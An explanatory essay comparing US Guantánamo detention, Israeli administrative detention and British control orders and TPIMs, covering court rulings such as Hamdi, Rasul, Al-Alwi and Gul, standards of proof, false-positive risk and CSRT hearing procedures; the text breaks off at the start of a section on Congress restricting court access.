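# National security detention without trial: Guantánamo, Israeli administrative detention and British control orders

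## Detention without trial on security grounds

Preventive detention means holding a person for what they may do, rather than to punish them for a proven crime. Most legal systems allow some forms of it, such as confining psychiatric patients who threaten others and quarantining people who carry a dangerous infection. Security detention is more contested. A government locks someone up or restricts their daily life, without first convicting them of a crime, because it believes they will take part in terrorism or an armed attack.

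The United States, Israel and Britain have all detained or restricted people without trial on security grounds since 2001. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military began bringing prisoners to its naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. *End 24 Years Of Injustice*, a campaign page by Close Guantánamo, puts the total at 779. Israel had used detention without trial for much longer. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Occupied Palestinian Territories* traces the practice to the British Mandate, the period before 1948 when Britain governed Palestine. Britain imprisoned a small number of foreign suspects from late 2001, then replaced prison in 2005 with control orders, which restricted where suspects lived, where they went and whom they contacted. Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (TPIMs) replaced control orders in 2011. Both British measures stop short of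 prison, but they work much like the American and Israeli powers in that an official acts on intelligence about a future risk, without needing a criminal conviction.

### Punishment, remand and war

Criminal punishment concerns a past act. A prosecutor names the act in a charge, the defence sees the evidence, the court must be sure of guilt, and the length of the sentence usually bears some relation to the crime. The proper length of preventive detention is hard to state because there is no such act to measure it against, and the danger might last a month or a lifetime.

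Remand, the jailing of an accused person before trial, is also partly preventive, since judges order it for people who may flee, threaten witnesses or offend again. Unlike security detention, remand is part of a criminal case and ends when the accused is convicted or acquitted at trial.

Law-of-war detention is the holding of enemy forces without charge to keep them out of the fighting until hostilities end. Captors need only know that a soldier belongs to the other side, not that he committed a crime. The United States treats Guantánamo as detention of this kind, under the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), which Congress passed three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One prisoner there is facing a military trial over the bombing of the warship USS Cole. In *Guantanamo Dispatch*, the journalist Rosenberg (2026) points out that the military could go on holding him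 indefinitely even if the jury acquitted him. An acquittal would rule out punishment, but the wartime ground for holding him would remain.

Administrative detention is detention ordered by an official or a military commander rather than a criminal court. It overlaps with preventive detention, which is defined by its purpose, and the Israeli system is both. Israel's prison service statistics, published by the Israeli rights group HaMoked in *11,040 "Security" Inmates Are Held In Prisons Inside Israel*, list sentenced prisoners, remand detainees, administrative detainees and "unlawful combatants" separately. The last category comes from a 2002 Israeli law and is closer to law-of-war detention. It covers people who took part, directly or indirectly, in hostile acts against Israel, or who belong to a force that does so, and who do not qualify as prisoners of war. HaMoked objects that international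 law has no such category. Israel uses the law for detainees from Gaza, 1,287 of them according to a government filing described in the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel's *Press Release, 6 January 2026* (2026).

Headline figures for detainees without a conviction can include people awaiting trial as well as administrative detainees. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that most of the nearly 7,000 Palestinians in Israeli security detention in November 2023 had no conviction, but only about 2,000 of them were administrative detainees.

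### Why a state may choose not to prosecute

The obvious way to deal with a suspected terrorist is to put them on trial. Governments give several reasons for not doing so, some stronger than others.

The most common argument for detention without trial is that a trial would expose a source. A defendant is normally entitled to see the evidence and question the witnesses, but the evidence may come from an informant inside an armed group, a tapped telephone or a foreign intelligence service that shared it in confidence. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Holding Over 1,000 Palestinians without Charge, Most Since 2003* reports the Israeli government's position that administrative detention lets the authorities hold dangerous militants without revealing incriminating material. Palestinians and rights groups reply that secrecy makes a defence impossible. These positions are compatible. An informant may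 well be in danger, and a detainee who does not know what the informant said cannot show that it was a lie or a case of mistaken identity.

Some evidence is unusable in a criminal court for reasons other than secrecy. British law keeps the content of most domestic telephone intercepts out of criminal trials, and soldiers who capture someone in a battle rarely record who found which weapon where. Torture creates a more serious bar, because the UN Convention against Torture forbids courts to rely on statements extracted by torture, except as evidence against the torturer. The CIA tortured Abu Zubaydah in its secret prisons, and he had spent 20 years at Guantánamo without charge when a board reviewed his detention in September 2026, as Finley reported in *Man accused of ties to bin Laden and tortured after 9/11* (2026). Any prosecutor who charged him now would need evidence that did not derive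 from what he said under torture. The state created this difficulty through its own misconduct, so it is a poor argument for letting the state detain him without trial.

A further reason is that no crime has yet taken place. The Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem, as summarised by the Malaysian news agency Bernama, defines administrative detention as holding a person who has committed no offence on the ground that they plan to break the law in future. Modern criminal law weakens this argument because it applies long before an attack. Conspiracy and membership of a banned organisation are crimes, and in Britain any preparation for an act of terrorism has been an offence since 2006. Someone with a real plan has often broken one of these laws already. That leaves preventive detention for people who seem likely to form a plan, or whose plan the authorities cannot prove.

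Governments have little reason to publicise this last possibility. Sometimes the evidence is thin. In other cases politics obstructs the prosecution. Lewin (2026), in *Justice in the 9/11 Case is Long Overdue*, argues that political decisions under five administrations have paralysed the prosecution of the men accused of planning the September 11 attacks. It is very difficult for outsiders to tell a strong secret case from a weak one, because the state is withholding the material that would settle the matter.

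### Two kinds of error

A system that detains people based on predictions that they are dangerous will make two kinds of mistake. It will release, or never detain, some people who go on to do harm, and it will detain others, called false positives, who would have harmed no one.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 out of 1,000 suspects would carry out an attack, and that officials judge dangerous and harmless suspects alike with 90% accuracy. They will detain 45 of the 50 dangerous people and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the 140 detainees will be false positives. This happens because harmless suspects so outnumber dangerous ones that a 10% error rate among the harmless produces more detainees than a 90% success rate among the dangerous. If half of the suspects were dangerous, the same officials would detain 450 dangerous people and 50 harmless ones. The share of detainees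 who are harmless therefore depends heavily on how carefully the authorities choose their suspects.

In the first case, the five dangerous people whom officials left free may each carry out an attack, and the public would see the funerals and the inquiry that followed. Detaining the 95 harmless people produces no such event. They attack nobody, but neither do the 45 dangerous detainees while in prison, so an official who detains a harmless person can sincerely count the quiet that follows as a success. Officials therefore have an incentive to detain too many people, and ordinary experience does little to correct it.

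Some errors can be detected, because whether a man belonged to an armed group in 2001 is a question about the past that documents or witnesses may answer. According to Close Guantánamo, many of the early prisoners said the military had seized them by mistake, and someone with the necessary power could check such a claim. But no document can prove that the same man would not attack someone next year. The behavior of released detainees gives some indirect evidence, but governments tend to free the people they consider least dangerous, and years in prison may change a person for better or worse.

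The difficulty also appears in individual cases. Israeli forces detained the Palestinian social worker Ayman Bani Owda on 17 November 2025, and a military court confirmed a six-month order against him on 14 December. Amnesty International's *Israel/Occupied Palestinian Territory* says he was detained for his human rights work and demands his release. If he goes home and lives peacefully, that outcome will fit both Amnesty's account and that of a commander who thinks detention deterred him.

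B'Tselem says that Israeli judges approve the vast majority of detention orders and provide only a semblance of oversight, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rights Organizations Slam Israel's Administrative Detentions, Use of spyware Against Palestinians*. But judges would also approve most orders if commanders brought only strong cases, so the approval rate alone cannot show whether the oversight is adequate. That depends on what the judges saw and how hard they tested it.

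### Proof, habeas corpus and derogation

A standard of proof is the degree of confidence a decision-maker must reach. Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil disputes, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. This standard is called the preponderance of the evidence or, in British law, the balance of probabilities. Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard. It requires some facts that would make a sensible person suspect, and such suspicions can be reasonable even if they are wrong more often than right. Reasonable belief requires more than suspicion, but the decision-maker need not find the claim proved.

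At Abu Zubaydah's hearing, a US official said the detainee had "probably" been one of Osama bin Laden's most trusted facilitators. His lawyer and his government-assigned representative agreed that he had known bin Laden but denied that he had ever joined al-Qaeda. Taken at face value, "probably" would meet the preponderance-of-the-evidence standard but fall well short of the standard for a criminal conviction. Under any standard, proving that a man once helped al-Qaeda does not prove that he would do so today.

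Habeas corpus is a court procedure in which the jailer must show a lawful basis for holding someone. If the jailer cannot, the judge can order the prisoner's release. The prisoner does not have to prove innocence, and the judge does not decide on a punishment. The procedure protects strongly against detention that no law permits, but it is weaker when the law permits a great deal, because a detention can be lawful and still be unnecessary.

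The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, prohibits arbitrary detention. The European Convention on Human Rights goes further by listing the only grounds on which a state may take away someone's liberty, and open-ended detention of a terrorism suspect without charge is not among them. Both treaties let a state derogate, or formally suspend some of its duties, when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and never from the ban on torture. Britain derogated in 2001 to imprison foreign suspects. Israel has derogated from the Covenant's article on liberty since it ratified the treaty in 1991. The United States has not derogated for Guantánamo and relies on the law of war.

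### The three systems side by side

The table gives the main rules in short form. The Israeli row describes the West Bank, where most administrative detainees come from.

| System | Who decides | On what test | For how long | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guantánamo (United States) | The military, under the AUMF | The man was part of al-Qaeda, the Taliban or an associated force, or substantially supported one | Until hostilities end, with no set date | Federal judges, through habeas corpus, decide whether detention is lawful; the Periodic Review Board (PRB), a panel of government agencies, decides whether it is still needed |
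| Administrative detention (Israel) | A regional military commander | Reasonable grounds to think that the security of the area or the public requires it | Up to six months per order, renewable without limit | A military judge, then a military appeals court, then the Supreme Court on petition |
| Control orders and TPIMs (Britain) | The Home Secretary, the interior minister | Control order: reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. TPIM: at present, reasonable belief. Both: the restrictions must be necessary to protect the public | Control order: 12 months, renewable without limit. TPIM: one year at a time, up to five | The High Court |

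The systems differ greatly in size. Guantánamo held 15 men on 3 September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here's who's left in Guantanamo Bay* (2026). Israel held about 3,100 administrative detainees on 25 November 2026, according to a Palestinian prisoners' media office cited in Safa's Arabic news report *ورقة تحليلية حول واقع الأسرى في سجون الاحتلال حتى 25 أكتوبر* (2026). The Home Office's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 September 2025 to 30 November 2025)* (2026) records two TPIM notices in force in Britain on 30 November 2025. People under these notices live outside prison, but breaching the restrictions is a crime. In October 2025 a court sentenced one of them to 15 months after a guilty plea to four breaches.

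The systems can be compared in more detail by what the state must show, who may see the evidence, when detention ends, and who can order release.

The United States must show that a suspect is connected with an armed group, which is mostly a matter of past fact. Israel must show that the suspect poses a future danger. The British test combines a finding about past or present conduct with a judgment that restrictions are necessary. All three systems let judges consider closed material, which is evidence the suspect does not see. They differ over how much the suspect learns about it and whether anyone can challenge it on the suspect's behalf.

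Administrative detention can last longer than the term stated in an order. The freelance journalist Hatem Hamdan, whom Israeli soldiers arrested in February 2026, received a four-month order but went home after nearly eight months, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' case file *Hatem Hamdan*. The German broadcaster DW reports that some administrative detainees have spent more than two years in custody.

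Finally, release may depend on someone other than the reviewer. Guantánamo's Periodic Review Board (PRB) considers the intelligence, the detainee's conduct and his prospects after release, but not whether his detention is legal, as The Intercept (2016) explains. If the board approves his release, the government must still find a country to take him. Uthman Abdul al-Rahim Muhammed Uthman, a Yemeni who reached Guantánamo in January 2002, was cleared in May 2021. He left for Oman more than three and a half years later, in January 2025, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. transfers 11 Yemeni prisoners from Guantánamo to Oman* (2025).

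## Holding fighters until hostilities end

The American case for Guantánamo rests on law-of-war detention, which began as a rule that armies developed for each other's soldiers. The law of war permits soldiers to fight, so a captured soldier has usually committed no crime and his captivity implies no guilt. It only keeps him from returning to his unit, and his captor must send him home once the fighting stops.

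The duty to release prisoners of war comes from Article 118 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, which requires captors to free them "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities". A 1929 convention had tied repatriation to the conclusion of peace. According to a *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Al-Alwi v. Trump*, some governments used this after the Second World War to keep prisoners long after combat had ended, arguing that nobody had signed a treaty or armistice. The 1949 drafters therefore made release depend on whether the fighting had stopped.

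Fighters can be held until hostilities end, but even in a conflict between states, that date can be disputed. Thailand captured 18 Cambodian soldiers in July 2025 and held them for five months, despite a ceasefire that July. The International Committee of the Red Cross visited them four times, and Thailand sent them home after a second ceasefire in December. Still, nobody doubted that they were soldiers, and Thailand could agree a ceasefire with Cambodia's government. The United States applied the same rule to al-Qaeda, which has no uniforms and no government, in a conflict with no obvious end.

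### The AUMF and the Hamdi case

In the AUMF, Congress let the President use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons he determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or harboured those responsible. The stated aim is to prevent further international terrorism against the United States by the same actors. The text does not mention detention, name a country or set an end date.

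The first issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) was whether Congress's 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force allowed the military to imprison people. Yaser Hamdi was born in Louisiana and grew up in Saudi Arabia. An Afghan alliance fighting the Taliban seized him in 2001 and handed him to American forces. They took him to Guantánamo, then moved him to a naval prison in Virginia when they learned he was a US citizen. His father said he had gone to Afghanistan to do relief work less than two months before the September 11 attacks. The government's only evidence in court was a written statement by Michael Mobbs, a Defense Department official who had reviewed the records. According to Mobbs, Hamdi had joined a Taliban unit, trained with it and given up his rifle when it surrendered. The trial judge called the statement "little more than the government's 'say-so.'"

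Justice O'Connor, writing for four of the nine justices, concluded that Congress had authorised the detention. She reasoned that detaining captured fighters to keep them from returning to battle is such a basic part of war that a power to use force includes it. Justice Thomas agreed that the government had the authority, which made a majority. The ruling also meant that the detention satisfied a 1971 law that forbids imprisoning a citizen except under an Act of Congress. Congress had passed that law partly to prevent a repeat of the wartime internment of Japanese Americans.

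O'Connor limited the category to people who were part of or supporting hostile forces in Afghanistan and who had engaged in armed conflict against the United States there. She added that the AUMF did not authorise indefinite detention for interrogation.

The second holding was that a citizen who disputes the label of enemy combatant must have a meaningful chance to contest the facts before a neutral decision-maker. The appeals court had thought a hearing unnecessary because Hamdi's capture in a combat zone was undisputed. O'Connor replied that Hamdi had conceded nothing, since the government had not let him speak for himself, and that living in a country at war is different from being captured in battle. She also refused to let judges assume that the Mobbs statement was accurate. Justices Souter and Ginsburg thought the detention was unauthorised but joined her on the need for a hearing.

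The hearing that Justice O'Connor required in Hamdi v. Rumsfeld offered much less protection than a criminal trial. The government could use hearsay, and the tribunal could presume the government's evidence correct if the detainee had a chance to rebut it. Hamdi never received such a hearing. The government sent him to Saudi Arabia in October 2004, after he agreed to give up his American citizenship.

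### Membership in place of danger

Congress wrote the detention standard into law in section 1021 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2012. The section affirmed that the military may hold people who took part in or aided the September 11 attacks, or who harboured those responsible. It may also hold anyone who was "part of or substantially supported" al-Qaeda, the Taliban or associated forces engaged in hostilities against the United States or its coalition partners. The military may detain these people without trial until the hostilities authorised by the AUMF end. The standard is wider than O'Connor's category because the government does not have to show that the individual fought.

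Judges decide whether someone was "part of" al-Qaeda by looking at what he did, since few members had a formal rank. In *Gul v. Biden*, Bradatan (2022) lists the kinds of evidence they consider: the route he travelled, whether he stayed at an al-Qaeda guesthouse or attended a training camp, and who was with him when he was captured. An associated force is an organised armed group that fights alongside al-Qaeda or the Taliban against the United States or its partners. "Substantial support" has covered a businessman who gave the Taliban and al-Qaeda financial help.

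Under this test, the authority to detain a man depends on whether hostilities continue, not on whether he would attack anyone if freed. In *Ali v. Trump* (2020), the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, repeated an earlier ruling that detention authority is "not dependent on whether an individual would pose a threat".

In a conventional war, membership of the enemy's army is a reasonable guide to whether a prisoner would be dangerous if released. A soldier sent home mid-war will probably be ordered to fight again, whatever his own wishes. Membership of a scattered armed group is a poorer guide, because the group may no longer exist in the form the detainee joined, or may have no means of calling him back.

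It is also harder to prove. Abdul Razak Ali, an Algerian, was in a guesthouse in Faisalabad, Pakistan, when American and Pakistani forces raided it in March 2002. Abu Zubaydah was living there too, along with former training-camp instructors and explosives experts. Ali's lawyers described his time there as an "eighteen-day stay in a guest-house". The trial judge relied on that stay and on evidence that he had been with Abu Zubaydah's group in Afghanistan, on English lessons he took through one of its training programmes, and on his statement, when first interrogated, that he had gone to Afghanistan to fight the Americans.

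The judge found it more likely than not that Ali belonged to the group and that the group was an associated force, so it did not matter whether Ali had ever joined al-Qaeda itself. The evidence shows a good deal more than associating with the wrong people. But the standard of proof is low for such a long detention. A judge who is 60% sure that a man was a member must uphold his detention, and the detainee then faces the same open-ended term as someone whose membership nobody disputes.

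### A war that can outlast a prisoner

Hamdi had objected that a war against terrorism might never end. The government itself thought a formal ceasefire unlikely, and O'Connor accepted that if it did not consider the war won for two generations, Hamdi could be a prisoner for the rest of his life. She did not have to resolve the problem in 2004, because American troops were still fighting the Taliban. But she wrote that if the conflict became "entirely unlike" the wars that had shaped the law, the Court's understanding of the AUMF "may unravel".

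Moath al-Alwi, a Yemeni held at Guantánamo since 2002, relied on that remark in a habeas corpus petition filed in 2015. He had stayed in Taliban guesthouses, attended a training camp and joined a combat unit led by an al-Qaeda official, though the government produced no evidence that he had used arms against American forces. He no longer disputed that he was an enemy combatant. His lawyers argued that the power to hold him had unravelled because the conflict had lasted so long, spread so widely and involved such a variety of parties. Alternatively, they argued that the particular conflict in which he was captured had ended in 2014, when President Obama announced the end of the American combat mission and the United States agreed with Afghanistan not to conduct combat operations there.

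In *Al-Alwi v. Trump* (2018), the D.C. Circuit rejected al-Alwi's arguments that the war had gone on too long to justify his detention and that it was over. On the first, the court said that O'Connor had raised only a possibility and that al-Alwi could identify no rule of international law that ends detention during a long war. On the second, it called the termination of a war "a political act", following a 1948 case in which the Supreme Court accepted the government's view that the war with Germany continued years after the German surrender. The executive maintained that hostilities persisted, and the evidence supported it. American aircraft had released 847 weapons in 2015, and al-Alwi's own lawyer conceded that there was still "a shooting war in Afghanistan".

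That concession made it very hard to argue that the fighting had ended. The court's answer to the unravelling argument is less convincing. The judges faulted al-Alwi for not proposing an established limit on detention, but O'Connor had warned that the established rules might not fit a very unusual war.

The Supreme Court declined to hear *Al-Alwi v. Trump*. In a separate statement, Breyer (2019) wrote that it was "past time to confront" the question left open by O'Connor's 2004 opinion in *Hamdi*, which he had joined. He pointed out that al-Alwi could spend the rest of his life in detention because of his status as an enemy combatant "a generation ago", even though the current conflict might differ substantially from the one Congress had anticipated. No other justice joined the statement, and it had no legal effect.

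Al-Alwi left Guantánamo in January 2025, when the United States sent a group of 11 Yemenis to Oman. The executive chose to release him, and no court had limited how long it could hold him.

### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

The last American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021, and President Biden declared an end to the "forever war" there. The Nation's *As the War Ends, So Too Must the Detention* argued that the authority to hold 28 uncharged men was ending with the war, because Hamdi had approved detention while American troops were in active combat in Afghanistan. Several detainees made similar arguments in court, and all lost.

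In Khalid Qassim's case, *Anam v. Bush* (2023), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read *Hamdi* as treating combat in Afghanistan as sufficient for detention but not necessary. The AUMF concerns a conflict with al-Qaeda and the Taliban wherever it takes place. In *Rahim v. Biden*, another judge of the same court contrasted the AUMF with the 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq, which specifies the country. On the wording of the statute, the judges had the stronger argument.

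The government had less evidence of continuing hostilities than in al-Alwi's case. It relied on testimony from generals that al-Qaeda still wanted to attack the United States, an October 2021 airstrike in Syria believed to have killed a senior al-Qaeda leader, and partly classified declarations about counterterrorism deployments. A Pentagon official had told Congress that the threat of externally directed attacks on the American homeland was at its lowest since 2001. The judges held that the executive's view controls if the record adequately supports it.

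Muhammed Rahim's lawyers said that whether hostilities had ended was a legal question for the court. They cited a 2020 commentary on Article 118, which explains that a war can be over despite sporadic violence by remnants of the losing side. The judge answered that international law does not displace deference to the political branches. By contrast, Just Security's *Al-Alwi and the Unraveling of Detention Authority* quotes the British position that the end of active hostilities is "a question of fact", and reports similar views from Germany and Canada.

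American judges look at the facts only to check that they support what the government has already decided. This brings back some of the problem Article 118 was written to solve, because a government can again prolong detention by declining to say that its war is over.

### When an armed group makes peace

Asadullah Haroon Gul, an Afghan, also lost his argument about the withdrawal. But in October 2021 the same judge, Amit Mehta, granted his habeas petition on another ground, the first such success for a Guantánamo detainee in many years.

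Gul had been a commander in Hezb-e-Islami Gulbuddin (HIG), an Afghan armed group that fought alongside al-Qaeda. Afghan forces captured him in 2007. HIG made peace with the Afghan government in 2016, and in 2018 the Justice Department stopped citing his membership as a basis for detaining him. In *Gul v. Biden* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia therefore had to decide whether the military could keep holding him based on what he had done as a member of HIG, even though the group had stopped fighting.

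The government argued that Gul's actions had also made him part of al-Qaeda. Mehta accepted evidence that Gul had gone to Tora Bora with other HIG members to help Osama bin Laden escape, and had later carried messages and money for al-Qaeda. Bradatan explains that this was not enough, because Gul had done these things as a HIG member, and helping al-Qaeda was what made HIG an associated force. If such help also made each member part of al-Qaeda, the separate category of associated forces would be redundant. The government argued alternatively that Gul had substantially supported al-Qaeda, but Mehta held that this ground for detention applies only to civilians.

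The case shows that the rule can end a detention while the wider war goes on. It did so here because HIG had leaders who could make peace and, by the court's account, its members benefited from that peace. Chesney (2021), in *Guantanamo, the Courts and the Shrinking Scope of U.S. Military Detention Authority*, concluded that the power to detain shrinks as the set of organisations in the conflict changes. Al-Qaeda has made no such peace, so its members cannot win release on the same ground.

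The ruling also shows that the legal test has little to do with how dangerous a detainee is. On the court's findings, Gul had done more for al-Qaeda than many men who lost their cases, but he won because of what his organisation did nine years after his capture. The PRB had separately approved him for transfer that month, and he left for Qatar in June 2022.

### Detention after an acquittal

The power to detain does not depend on guilt, so the government can keep holding a detainee who is acquitted. Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri is accused of organising the attack on the USS Cole that killed 17 American sailors in Yemen in October 2000. In October 2026, a judge found him competent to stand trial (Rosenberg, 2026, *Trial Judge Finds Defendant in USS Cole Bombing Case Competent*). His is the first death penalty case to reach trial at Guantánamo. The court had chosen eight jurors when it went into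 recess in November (Rosenberg, 2026, *USS Cole Bombing Trial Recesses With First 8 Jury Members Chosen*).

In September, Rosenberg described the position that the military could go on holding him after an acquittal. This follows from the different questions that a jury and a habeas judge decide. The jury must decide whether the prosecution has proved particular crimes beyond reasonable doubt, while the judge decides whether he was more likely than not part of al-Qaeda. Jurors could doubt that he organised the bombing while a judge remained satisfied that he was a member.

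Detention after an acquittal is less strange in an ordinary war. A prisoner of war acquitted of a war crime returns to the prison camp, then goes home with the other prisoners when the fighting ends. For detainees at Guantánamo, that end may never come, so an acquittal could spare al-Nashiri execution and still leave him in prison for life.

The government has not always used this power. It claimed the right to hold Salim Hamdan, bin Laden's driver, after his sentence ended, but sent him to Yemen in November 2008, about a month before it was due to end.

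### Should the test be danger instead?

Supporters of the membership rule can argue that it depends on a man's past, which evidence can settle, rather than on predictions by officials who fear blame for a bad release. The rule also protects prisoners, because even a committed and capable fighter must be released when hostilities end, whereas a detention power based on danger alone could continue into peacetime. Supporters can also argue that it would be unfair to give members of al-Qaeda an earlier release than the law gives uniformed soldiers. Ali's lawyers conceded that they would have had no such objection to his detention in a traditional war of the same length.

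The argument for an individual test is that if detention is meant to keep a fighter from returning to battle, the reason for holding him ends once he is unable or unwilling to return. In a short war, the captor can reasonably skip the test, because checking every prisoner would be impractical and a prisoner held needlessly loses a few years. After two decades, with only a few dozen prisoners left, individual checks are easy and a prisoner held needlessly may lose most of his life. Ali wanted the government to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that his release would create specific dangers. The D.C. Circuit refused, mainly because its earlier decisions had settled the standard of proof. His claim relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, and in *Al-Hela v. Biden* (2023) the full appeals court later left open whether that guarantee applies at Guantánamo.

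Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. The Periodic Review Board had kept Ali in detention partly because he refused to take part in its review, which left it unable to assess how dangerous he currently was. Under the test he proposed, that uncertainty would have counted in his favour. He returned to Algeria in 2023 after the board approved his transfer, although the government still maintained that hostilities were continuing.

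The *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Al-Alwi v. Trump* considers other limits. One is a fixed maximum term, perhaps shorter for the infirm than for the able-bodied. Another is to tie each detention to the conflict that justified it, so that Taliban fighters would be released after peace with the Taliban even if the war with al-Qaeda continued. The comment also discusses individual review, which the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith proposed, but warns that review within the executive is open to political interference.

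An individual test could be added to the membership rule. The government would first have to prove membership and continuing hostilities and, after some years, also prove that the detainee is currently dangerous. This would give detainees another ground for release without giving the government a new ground for detention. The main objection is that predictions of danger would still be unreliable, but mistaken predictions would concern people whom the government can already hold under the present rule.

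The Periodic Review Board already makes judgments of this kind. But the judges in Ali's case expressly did not decide what legal protection a detainee has if the board approves his release and the military continues to hold him, as happened to Uthman.

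## How Guantánamo detainees gained access to the courts

Al-Alwi, Ali and Gul could challenge their detention only because a federal court had the power to hear them. Foreigners at Guantánamo did not have access to the courts at first. In 2002 and 2003, the federal courts in Washington ruled that they had no authority over the base. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2004, but Congress then passed two statutes to undo that ruling, and the detainees had no secure right to a hearing until June 2008.

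### Why the military used a base in Cuba

The United States occupies 45 square miles of land and water at Guantánamo Bay under a lease it signed with Cuba in 1903. The lease leaves Cuba with "ultimate sovereignty" but gives the United States "complete jurisdiction and control", so no Cuban court has authority over the people held there. A 1934 treaty keeps the lease in force until both governments agree to change it or the United States leaves.

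Government lawyers thought this arrangement would also put the base outside the jurisdiction of American courts. Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that domestic law would never apply there, The New York Times reported in June 2008. Two of them, Patrick Philbin and John Yoo, told the Pentagon in a memo of 28 December 2001 that a federal court "could not properly exercise habeas jurisdiction" over a foreigner detained at the base. The first prisoners arrived the following month.

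The memo cited a case about German prisoners after the Second World War. Graber and Whittington explain in *Johnson v. Eisentrager* that the United States accused Lothar Eisentrager, a German intelligence officer in China, and 26 other Germans of continuing to help Japan after Germany surrendered. A military commission acquitted six and sentenced the other 21 to between five years and life in Landsberg Prison, in occupied Germany. The convicted men asked a court in Washington for habeas corpus.

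In *Johnson v. Eisentrager* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against German prisoners seeking habeas corpus. Justice Jackson's opinion listed six facts about each man: he was an enemy alien, had never lived in the United States, was captured abroad and held as a prisoner of war, had been convicted by a military commission abroad, had committed his offences abroad, and was imprisoned abroad. Jackson added that the prisoners had never been "within any territory over which the United States is sovereign", and that the army would have to find ships, guards and rations to bring them to a hearing. He did not say which of these reasons would have been enough alone. Some of the six facts also applied to Guantánamo detainees, but they had received no trial, and lawyers argued for several years over how much that mattered.

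### Rasul v. Bush (2004)

In 2002 relatives of two Australians and 12 Kuwaitis at Guantánamo sued on their behalf. They said the men had never fought the United States, and the military had not charged them or let them see a lawyer or a tribunal. The government replied that the United States merely "uses and occupies" Cuban territory at the base, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. Two lower courts relied on *Eisentrager* and dismissed the cases.

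In *Rasul v. Bush*, decided on the same day as *Hamdi* in 2004, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal courts could consider the legality of these detentions.

Justice Stevens based the ruling on the habeas statute rather than the Constitution. The statute lets district courts act "within their respective jurisdictions". In 1948 the Court had taken this to mean that the prisoner must be inside the court's district, which left the Germans at Landsberg without a claim under the statute. *Eisentrager* therefore dealt mainly with whether the Constitution gave them one. In 1973 the Court changed its reading, reasoning that a habeas order is addressed to the jailer, so a court needs authority only over him. Nobody disputed that the court in Washington had authority over the officials responsible for Guantánamo.

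The government also relied on the presumption that American statutes do not apply abroad. Stevens answered that this presumption did not apply in a place under complete American control. The government had conceded that an American citizen at the base could seek habeas corpus, and the statute does not distinguish between citizens and foreigners.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, objected that the 1973 decision concerned a prisoner in Alabama contesting a charge in Kentucky, and never mentioned *Eisentrager*. He accused the majority of springing "a trap on the Executive", which had relied on settled law when it chose the base. Justice Kennedy agreed with the majority's result but, like Scalia, found its reading of the 1973 decision implausible. He asked instead whether the facts resembled those in *Eisentrager*, and thought they did not, because Guantánamo was an American territory "in every practical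 respect" and the government was holding the men indefinitely without any proceeding to establish who they were.

The Court did not decide what rights the detainees could enforce once in court. And because its ruling interpreted a statute, Congress could reverse it by amending the statute.

### Inside a CSRT hearing

The Pentagon was the first to respond to *Rasul* and *Hamdi*. On 7 July 2004, nine days after the rulings, the Deputy Secretary of Defense created the Combatant Status Review Tribunals (CSRTs). The government said the tribunals' procedures met the requirements that Justice O'Connor had set out for citizens in *Hamdi*. A panel of three military officers decided whether each detainee was an "enemy combatant", which the Pentagon defined to include people who had supported al-Qaeda or the Taliban as well as those who had fought.

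The detainee had no lawyer. The military gave him a "personal representative", an officer who could help him prepare and find witnesses but who, under the tribunal rules, was not his advocate. The representative could read the classified file and comment on it to the panel, but the detainee could see only the unclassified evidence and a summary of the allegations.

At the hearing, the detainee could testify, offer documents and question any witness who appeared. He could call his own witnesses if the panel considered them "reasonably available". The panel could accept any hearsay it thought "relevant and helpful", so the government could rely on a written report of an informant's statements without producing the informant. The panel decided by a preponderance of the evidence, but had to presume that the government's evidence was valid unless the detainee rebutted it.

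These rules are much harsher together than they look individually. A presumption in favour of the government's evidence is tolerable if the detainee can challenge that evidence, but a CSRT detainee often had to rebut a document he had never seen. At one hearing, the panel accused Mustafa Ait Idir, an Algerian whom Bosnian police had handed to the Americans, of associating with a known al-Qaeda operative. He asked for the operative's name so that he could respond, and the president of the panel said he did not know it. Judge Joyce Hens Green quoted the exchange in a 2005 ruling in favour of a group of detainees.

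In *No-Hearing Hearings* (2006), Mark Denbeaux, Joshua Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall University's law school tried to measure how often such problems arose. They used Pentagon transcripts released to the Associated Press and the fuller files of 102 hearings, which had emerged through habeas cases. The government called no witnesses in any of the hearings they studied, and in 96% of cases it showed the detainee no documentary evidence beforehand. The panels refused every request for a witness from outside Guantánamo. In 78% of cases the personal representative met the detainee only once before the hearing, and in 81% the panel reached its decision the same day.

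The study also found that panels had first decided for the detainee in three of the 102 cases. The Pentagon convened new panels in all three, and these eventually classified each detainee as an enemy combatant. One detainee had won twice before a third panel ruled against him.

The two Denbeauxs represented Guantánamo detainees, and the 102 files were not a random sample. But the counts come from government documents and mostly concern simple facts, such as whether a witness appeared, so they are good evidence that the hearings rarely tested the government's case. They cannot be used to estimate how many detainees were wrongly classified, because a panel can reach the right answer by a bad procedure. The panels sometimes ruled against the government, finding that 38 of the 558 detainees who went through the process were not, or were no longer, enemy combatants.

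### Congress closes the courts

After *Rasul*, district judges in Washington disagreed about what rights the detainees had. In early 2005 Judge Richard Leon dismissed one group of cases, holding that the men had no rights a habeas court could enforce. Judge Green held that the detainees in another group had a constitutional right to due process.

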